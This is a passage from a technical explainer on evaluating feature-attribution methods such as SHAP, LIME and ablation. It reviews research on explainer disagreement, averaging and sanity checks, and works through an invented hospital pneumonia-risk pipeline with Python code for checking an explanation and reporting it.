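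An explainer that gave every input the same ranking would score 100% for robustness, so robustness, like stability between runs, doesn't prove accuracy. It's also unclear whether LIME is steadier than SHAP, because LIME scored higher on all five datasets here, but Conti and colleagues generally found SHAP steadier across repeated runs with fixed background data.

### Do more accurate models get better explanations?

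In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. The quality of the explanations was only weakly related to the models' accuracy, measured by F1 score.

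KernelSHAP's explanations tended to get worse as model accuracy rose. Faithfulness measures how well attributions match the change in a model's output when features are altered, and the best score is 1. On cases that all three types of model classified correctly, KernelSHAP's average faithfulness was 0.57 for models with F1 scores of 50–55% and 0.28 for those above 95%. Pereira and colleagues suspect that the more accurate models were trained on more complex datasets.

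The fixed sampling budget may have made this worse on the wider datasets. The datasets averaged 93 features, and one had 1,776, but KernelSHAP used only 200 samples per explanation. SHAP's default for 93 features is 2,234 samples.

LIME was more stable than KernelSHAP under small changes to the input but less faithful. LIME's average faithfulness on correctly classified cases ranged from −0.08 to 0.28, depending on the models' accuracy, so its stable explanations often revealed little about the model.

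Feature ablation scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on the faithfulness test, but it had an advantage because the test alters features and measures the change in output, which is almost how feature ablation calculates its attributions. On another test, which removes features in order of importance, the three methods scored about the same. The study didn't include neural networks, so it can't show whether explanation quality rises with accuracy for them.

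### Does disagreement mean that an explanation is wrong?

Explainers can give different results for the same model because they measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they describe the same behaviour of the model with the same type of measure, and still differ because of how they fill in absent features or handle interactions. By this definition, a gap between SHAP and permutation importance isn't a disagreement, because SHAP explains a prediction and permutation importance explains the model's overall accuracy.

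Even a single method can be used to answer different questions. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a paper on flood detection in radar images, points out that changing the baseline can serve a different scientific purpose. A lender might compare an applicant with the average borrower to see why the score is unusual, or with approved borrowers to see what prevented approval.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed", since each method follows from its own assumptions. The question is perfectly clear, though, if two programs estimate the same Shapley values with the same background and output scale. Suppose they give a feature attributions of $a$ and $b$, and the exact value is $\phi$. Then

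$$|a - b| \le |a - \phi| + |b - \phi|,$$

so at least one of the programs is wrong by half the gap or more. If KernelSHAP gives income 0.12 and TreeExplainer gives 0.04, one of them is off by at least 0.04. Disagreement of this kind is good evidence of an error, although it doesn't reveal which program made it.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because methods can share a fault. If the lender's wrapper scrambles the account histories, KernelExplainer and PermutationExplainer will both explain the scrambled model, and with enough samples they will agree exactly. The same happens if both use an unsuitable background or rely on impossible artificial rows.

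Developers can also train a neural network so that explainers agree more about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this that lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement. The resulting network may be simpler and easier to explain, but once agreement is a training goal, it is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### Should we average the explainers?

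Averaging is attractive because random errors partly cancel. If $L$ explainers estimate the same quantity, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and their errors have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{L}\right).$$

Averaging three explainers reduces the variance by two thirds if their errors are independent, but by only one third if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging does not reduce any error that all the explainers share.

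*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining the feature rankings of three neural-network explainers. In the 2025 paper, Vascotto and colleagues instead averaged explanations of a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They left out LIME and SHAP because both had low robustness. On the Adult dataset, the three separate explanations had robustness scores of 61%, 89% and 85%, and the averaged explanation scored 75%.

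Vascotto and colleagues state that a combined explanation can't be more robust than its best member. That was true in these tests, but an average can be more robust than any of its members when their errors are random and independent. In the earlier example, noise with the same variance as the true attributions limited the correlation between two runs to 0.5. Averaging three such explainers with independent noise raises that correlation to 0.75.

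The main objection is that an average of different quantities has no clear meaning. On the toy function $x_1x_2 + x_3$, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and LIME with a very narrow kernel gives 1, 1 and 1. Scaling each set so that its squares add up to 1, as Vascotto and colleagues do, makes the two comparable and gives an average of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.70. These numbers don't add up to the output difference of 2, and they aren't the slopes near the input. In the average, $x_3$ is 1.4 times as important as $x_1$, although the correct ratio is 2 for Shapley values and 1 for local slopes.

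Averaging can also hide disagreement between explainers. Vascotto and colleagues give the example of attributions of $v$, $v$ and $-2v$, which average to zero even though the feature is important according to every explainer. Their 2025 approach also averages across three models, so the result may not describe the model that makes the decision. The average also depends on which explainers are included. An average of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients is weighted towards sensitivity because two of the three methods measure it.

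In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested averaging and several voting rules as ways to combine ten explainers on image networks. They hid the 20 patches that each explanation ranked highest and measured how well the network still classified the images. A lower score is better, because it means the explanation found patches the network needed. On ImageNet photographs, the best single explainer scored 0.34, the simple average 0.37 and voting with all ten explainers between 0.35 and 0.39.

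Voting improved to between 0.30 and 0.32 when Xu and colleagues used only a set of the top explanations whose distances from the combined ranking fitted the pattern of errors that the voting rules assume. Some of the gain may come from dropping poor explanations. The result shows that the voted ranking finds influential patches, but not that it gives each patch the right share of the credit.

### How do practitioners choose?

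Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement and KernelSHAP was an option, they chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for Gradient × Input.

About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. KernelSHAP happened to be a defensible choice here because, with seven features, its Shapley values were exact for the chosen background. But choosing it for the same reasons on a model with 200 features would lead people to trust a noisy estimate.

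Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite algorithm or one with good documentation, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation described the model.

Choosing an explanation by intuition is particularly risky when the purpose is to find a model's faults. If a network relies on a defendant's race, an accurate explanation may look wrong to someone who expects prior convictions to matter most.

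## How should a practitioner set up and check an explanation?

In this invented example, a hospital uses a hybrid pipeline to decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A neural network turns each chest X-ray into 128 numbers. A boosted tree model combines these with ten measurements, including age, oxygen saturation, breathing rate and blood urea, and estimates the probability that the patient will deteriorate within two days. The hospital admits anyone above 30%. One patient scores 62%, and the doctor wants to know why.

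### Write down the question

"Why is the risk so high?" is too vague to answer with a computation. A usable version would be "Which inputs raised this patient's predicted probability compared with other pneumonia patients here, so that the doctor can check them for errors?"

That sentence settles several choices. The output to explain is the probability, because the doctor sees that number. The background data are pneumonia patients, since a comparison with healthy people would make every sign of pneumonia look important. The hospital draws them from 4,000 patients whose records it didn't use for training. Their average prediction is 18%, so the attributions have to account for 44 percentage points. Marginal replacement is appropriate because the doctor is asking about the deployed model. A study of what makes pneumonia worse would need a different method and several retrained networks.

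### Cut the pipeline and wrap it

The hospital treats the whole X-ray as one feature beside the ten columns, for eleven features in total. Explaining only the tree model would give attributions for 128 image numbers that a doctor couldn't interpret, and explaining every pixel would take far too much computation.

If the X-ray turns out to matter, the practitioner can run a second explanation that hides regions of the image and keeps the ten columns fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends replacing hidden pixels with a blurred or average image and describes zeros as almost always the wrong choice. Air appears black on an X-ray, so the network would treat a black patch as information about the lungs.

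The wrapper receives a row number in place of the X-ray and looks up the stored image features:

```python
def predict_risk(rows):
    rows = np.asarray(rows, dtype=float)
    image = IMAGE_FEATURES[rows[:, 0].astype(int)]
    table = np.hstack([rows[:, 1:], image])
    return tree_model.predict_proba(table)[:, 1]
```

The hospital then runs data from 500 recent patients through the wrapper and compares the results with the scores in their records, because calling the same code again wouldn't be an independent check. If all 500 scores differ, the likely causes are the wrong column order, class or model version. If only a few differ, the cause is more likely to be something that affects only some patients, such as a missing urea value.

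### Choose an explainer and estimate the cost

| What to explain | Inputs | First choice | If that takes too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model | Table | TreeExplainer with background rows | Fewer background rows |
| Stack of tree models with a logistic meta-model | Table | TreeExplainer on each base model, then a weighted sum | Fewer background rows |
| Neural network or hybrid pipeline | Up to 11 features or groups | KernelExplainer with all coalitions | Larger groups |
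| Neural network or hybrid pipeline | Dozens of columns | KernelExplainer or PermutationExplainer | DeepExplainer if every layer has a rule; G-DeepSHAP for a chain |
| Image or text network | Regions or phrases | KernelExplainer or LIME | GradientExplainer |
| Any model, for a global ranking | Table with true answers | Permutation importance, shuffling correlated columns together | Fewer shuffles |

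The hospital's eleven features form 2,046 coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones, so KernelExplainer can use them all. With 200 background patients, one run evaluates 409,200 rows. The tree model takes about two seconds at 200,000 rows per second. If the wrapper also ran the network on every row, at 100 images per second, the run would take 68 minutes. Memory also needs checking, because the wrapper expands each row to 138 columns, which takes about 450 megabytes per run.

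For comparison, Patel's explanations took about 2.5 seconds each for a random forest of 200 trees, with 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows. The hospital should time the explanations for three of its own patients and multiply to estimate the total, rather than rely on such figures.

### Start with problems whose answers are known

The explainer's first job should be a function simple enough to solve by hand. For a linear function, each exact Shapley value is the weight times the difference between the patient's value and the background average:

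```python
weights = np.arange(11) / 100
reference = shap.sample(POOL, 200, random_state=0)
explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(lambda rows: rows @ weights, reference)
values = explainer.shap_values(patient, nsamples=2046, l1_reg=0)
expected = weights * (patient - reference.mean(axis=0))
print(np.abs(values - expected).max())
```

`POOL` holds the 4,000 patients and `patient` is one row of eleven numbers. The first weight is zero, so the X-ray column should get an attribution of zero. An attribution that differs from zero by more than rounding error points to a mistake in the setup, such as columns in the wrong order or the default feature selection left on.

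LIME needs a different expected answer. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) cites work showing that LIME recovers a linear model's coefficients on tabular data with high probability. The user has to turn off LIME's default quartile split with `discretize_continuous=False`. Patel notes that each coefficient is then the slope per standard deviation of the training data. For permutation importance, if the linear function also supplies the target values, shuffling a column should raise the mean squared error by twice the squared weight times the column's variance.

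A linear function is too easy to reveal sampling error, because KernelSHAP can solve it exactly from a small number of coalitions. A product of two columns is harder. With one background row $b$, the exact attribution of $x_1$ in $x_1x_2$ is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 (x_1 - b_1)(x_2 + b_2).$$

For the input (3, 4) and the background (1, 2), this gives 6 for $x_1$ and, with the roles reversed, 4 for $x_2$. They add up to the output change of 10.

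Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small neural networks by hand to test explainers in this way. On weighted sums, KernelSHAP's mean squared error was zero to three decimals. On a logical AND of ten inputs, its error was 0.355, compared with 0.010 for another method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. KernelSHAP probably sampled too few coalitions (subsets of the inputs), since 1,022 would have covered them all.

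Their tests also exposed a fault in Captum. In one group of networks, some inputs added the same amount to every class's score and so couldn't affect the probabilities. Most explainers gave these inputs almost no credit, but Captum's DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, whereas the original DeepLIFT paper recommends applying it to the raw scores. Doing so reduced the error to zero.

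Lee and colleagues also trained networks to imitate the same functions, and most explainers had larger errors on the networks. A trained network may not have learned the intended function exactly, and then the expected answers are no longer correct. It's therefore better to write the test function directly, as in the code above.

### Add a column that the model ignores

The next test repeats the lender's test with random columns on the hospital's pipeline, but with only one extra column.

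With the extra column there are twelve features and 4,094 coalitions, so the hospital has to set `nsamples=4094` to use them all. With five extra columns instead of one, there would be 65,534 coalitions. KernelExplainer would then have to sample them, and the test would show noise that the eleven-feature explanation doesn't have. If the single extra column gets a clearly non-zero attribution despite full coverage, either the wrapper is reading it by mistake or the pipeline returns different predictions for identical rows.

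### Use the additivity check where it can fail

The additivity check is useful for DeepExplainer and TreeExplainer, but KernelSHAP always passes it. So the hospital adds the attributions to the average background prediction and compares the total with the 62% in the patient's record. A mismatch would show that the explanation is for a different output or a different version of the model.

### Repeat the run, then double the budget

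The hospital now runs the explainer ten times, drawing a new sample of 200 background patients each time. Every run uses all coalitions, so any variation in the attributions should come only from the background sample.

The X-ray ranks first in all ten runs and oxygen saturation second. Breathing rate and urea are much closer, with average attributions of 0.068 and 0.064. To find out whether their order is reliable, the hospital subtracts one from the other within each run, because both attributions depend on the same background patients. With an average difference $\bar d$, a standard deviation $s_d$ and ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is

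$$\bar d \pm 2.26\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{10}}.$$

If $s_d$ is 0.009, the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.010. It includes zero, so the two features are tied. About 22 runs would separate them if the average difference stayed at 0.004, but that difference is less than half a percentage point of risk and unlikely to matter to the doctor.

A difference between the explanations of two model versions is worth interpreting only if it is larger than the noise between runs. Using the same background rows and seeds for both versions removes much of that noise. KernelSHAP's coalition seed didn't work for Hwang and colleagues, so it's worth running the explanation twice with the same seed to check that the results match.

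Next, the hospital doubles the background to 400 patients. The standard deviation between runs should fall to about 71% of its previous value. With only ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by roughly a quarter, so the hospital should check for this drop across a few dozen patients, drawing separate backgrounds for each patient.

If the spread doesn't fall, the library may be cutting the background to a fixed size, or the pipeline may be random. If the average attributions change by more than the noise between runs, the sampling is probably biased. An explainer that samples coalitions also needs a separate test in which the number of coalitions is doubled.

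### Remove the most important features

If the explanation is right, replacing the patient's top features should lower the prediction more than replacing randomly chosen ones. The hospital replaces the X-ray, oxygen saturation and breathing rate with values from the background patients. The average prediction falls from 62% to 25%, compared with a fall to 50% when the hospital replaces three randomly chosen features.

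If the top features had done no better than random ones, the ranking would be suspect. Passing this test is weaker evidence here, because KernelSHAP already used these numbers to calculate the attributions. The prediction without the top three features is one of its 2,046 coalition values. The test is more demanding for LIME or DeepExplainer, which don't use those values.

Removing features creates artificial inputs, so a prediction may change because the new combination of values is unlike the training data rather than because the removed features were important. The removal test and KernelSHAP can both be wrong for this reason, and their agreement can then look like confirmation. The inputs are more realistic if all the replacement values come from one real patient who is similar in the remaining columns.

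Mumuni and Mumuni describe another response, remove and retrain (ROAR), which trains a new model after removing the features. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies it to tables as follows:

1. Compute attributions for the training rows and average them into one global ranking.
2. Replace the top 5% of features with their training averages in both the training and test data.
3. Retrain the model and measure its accuracy.
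4. Repeat for the top 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. A faster fall in accuracy means a better ranking.

The result of removing features depends on the score used to measure it. *AGOP-IxG* uses, among other datasets, the 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers described earlier. The original model's accuracy was 77.4%, slightly lower than always predicting "no default" would achieve, so removing even important features could hardly reduce it. A score based on the predicted probabilities would be more informative.

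ROAR also has the same weakness as any method that refits the model, because the new model can use a correlated feature in place of the one removed. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that ROAR's results can contradict theory and mislead. In one example, two retraining schemes removed 90% of the image features and produced similar-looking images, but their accuracies differed by more than 20%. ROAR can help compare explainers across a dataset, but it can't validate the explanation for the hospital's patient.

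### Randomise the model

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the explanations before and after. They also shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. An explanation that barely changes in either test can't be describing what the original network learned.

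Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions, passed. Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method, failed because its maps hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. After randomisation, its maps still looked like the original bird, but the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes that the numerical and visual results sometimes disagreed, so judging by eye isn't enough.

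In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the result depends on the images. If a handwritten digit is the only object in a picture, even a random network may respond to it, so the correct explanations for the trained and random networks may look alike. When they built tasks using images with two objects, only one of them relevant, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from poor ones.

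KernelSHAP uses only the pipeline's outputs, so it should pass the randomisation test easily, but the test can still catch a programming mistake. If the hospital randomises the network and the attributions don't change at all, the wrapper is probably still using features stored from the old network.

A planted shortcut is a more demanding test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it for text. The practitioner adds a known clue to the training data, confirms that the model uses it, and checks whether the explainer ranks it highly. The hospital could add a small mark to the X-rays of high-risk patients in a copy of the data and retrain the pipeline on that copy. If the retrained pipeline relies on the mark, an explanation by image region should rank the marked region highly.

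### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting explanations. It covers the question (the model and its output, the features, and the background), the method (how it treats absent features, how it samples, what it guarantees, and how large its errors are), and the evidence (a randomisation test, measures of accuracy and stability, and known weaknesses).

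Its worked example shows how a report can understate uncertainty. It describes TreeSHAP on a credit model with 1,000 background samples and reports no sampling error. That is true for those 1,000 rows, but a different sample of 1,000 could give different attributions.

The checklist leaves out software versions and failed runs, but both belong in the report. SHAP version 0.47.1 fixed incorrect values for tree models with missing data, so the same code can give different attributions after an upgrade. Failed runs may not be random. If every run fails for patients without a urea result, a summary of the successful runs excludes those patients.

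The five-run table for the rejected loan applicant is a good example of how to show the spread of ranks. Hwang and colleagues define the "stable core" as the features that rank in the top three in at least four of five runs, but they offer this rule as an illustration rather than a tested safety threshold. Conti and colleagues used 50 runs per case, which may take too long for a large network.

The hospital's report could look like this:

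> The predicted risk is 62%, compared with an average of 18% for the reference patients. The chest X-ray adds 17 points and oxygen saturation adds 11, ranking first and second in every run. Breathing rate adds 7 and urea adds 6; they rank third and fourth, but their order is unresolved. Age adds 2 and ranks between fifth and seventh, and the other six columns together add 1. The explanation is for pipeline 3.1 and uses KernelExplainer from SHAP 0.52.0, with all 2,046 coalitions and no feature selection. The figures come from ten runs (seeds 0–9), each with 200 patients drawn from 4,000 held out from training; two more runs ran out of memory. Because oxygen saturation and breathing rate are correlated, some artificial rows are unrealistic. The figures describe the model's prediction, not the effect of treatment.

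The last sentence helps prevent a dangerous misreading. An attribution of 11 points for oxygen saturation doesn't mean that giving the patient oxygen would lower the risk by 11 points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists similar causal claims from published papers and notes that they need strong additional assumptions.

If the hospital also runs LIME and gets a different ranking, it should first check that both explainers used the same output and features. It should then compare how they replace absent values and rerun each with more samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between the methods.

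### When to stop

The hospital should set its limits before seeing any results. It might decide to withhold an explanation if a known-answer test fails and nobody can find out why, or if the leading feature still changes in more than one run in ten with as much computation as the hospital can run. Otherwise, staff may keep changing the settings until the explanation looks sensible.

Alternatively, the hospital could train a simpler model, such as a logistic regression on the ten columns plus a radiologist's severity score for the X-ray. For log-odds, each attribution is then a weight times the feature's difference from its average. A doctor can check this with a calculator, without sampling coalitions or running an image network.

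The logistic regression may be less accurate than the pipeline. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, and with equal numbers of admissions the pipeline catches 102 of them and the logistic regression 99. Doctors may notice more wrong inputs when they can follow the simpler model's calculation, which could save more than three patients. But that benefit is a guess until the hospital tests it, whereas the three additional missed patients are a measured loss. Correlated columns can also make a simple model's weights hard to interpret. And if a neural network supplied the severity score instead of a radiologist, the logistic regression would still depend on the part that is hardest to explain.

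The other alternative is to keep the pipeline but give no individual explanation. The doctor would see the prediction, the input values and the pipeline's accuracy for similar patients. This avoids giving a false reason for the prediction, which could send the doctor looking for the wrong problem. But the doctor loses a chance to notice that the pipeline relied on a faulty measurement, and this isn't an option where the law requires reasons for a decision.

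The hospital could decide case by case, explaining the predictions that pass the stability limit and writing "no reliable ranking" for the rest. It should then count the patients without a ranking and check who they are, because those with unusual combinations of symptoms may go without an explanation most often. If many patients have no ranking, the hospital has more reason to use the simpler model.
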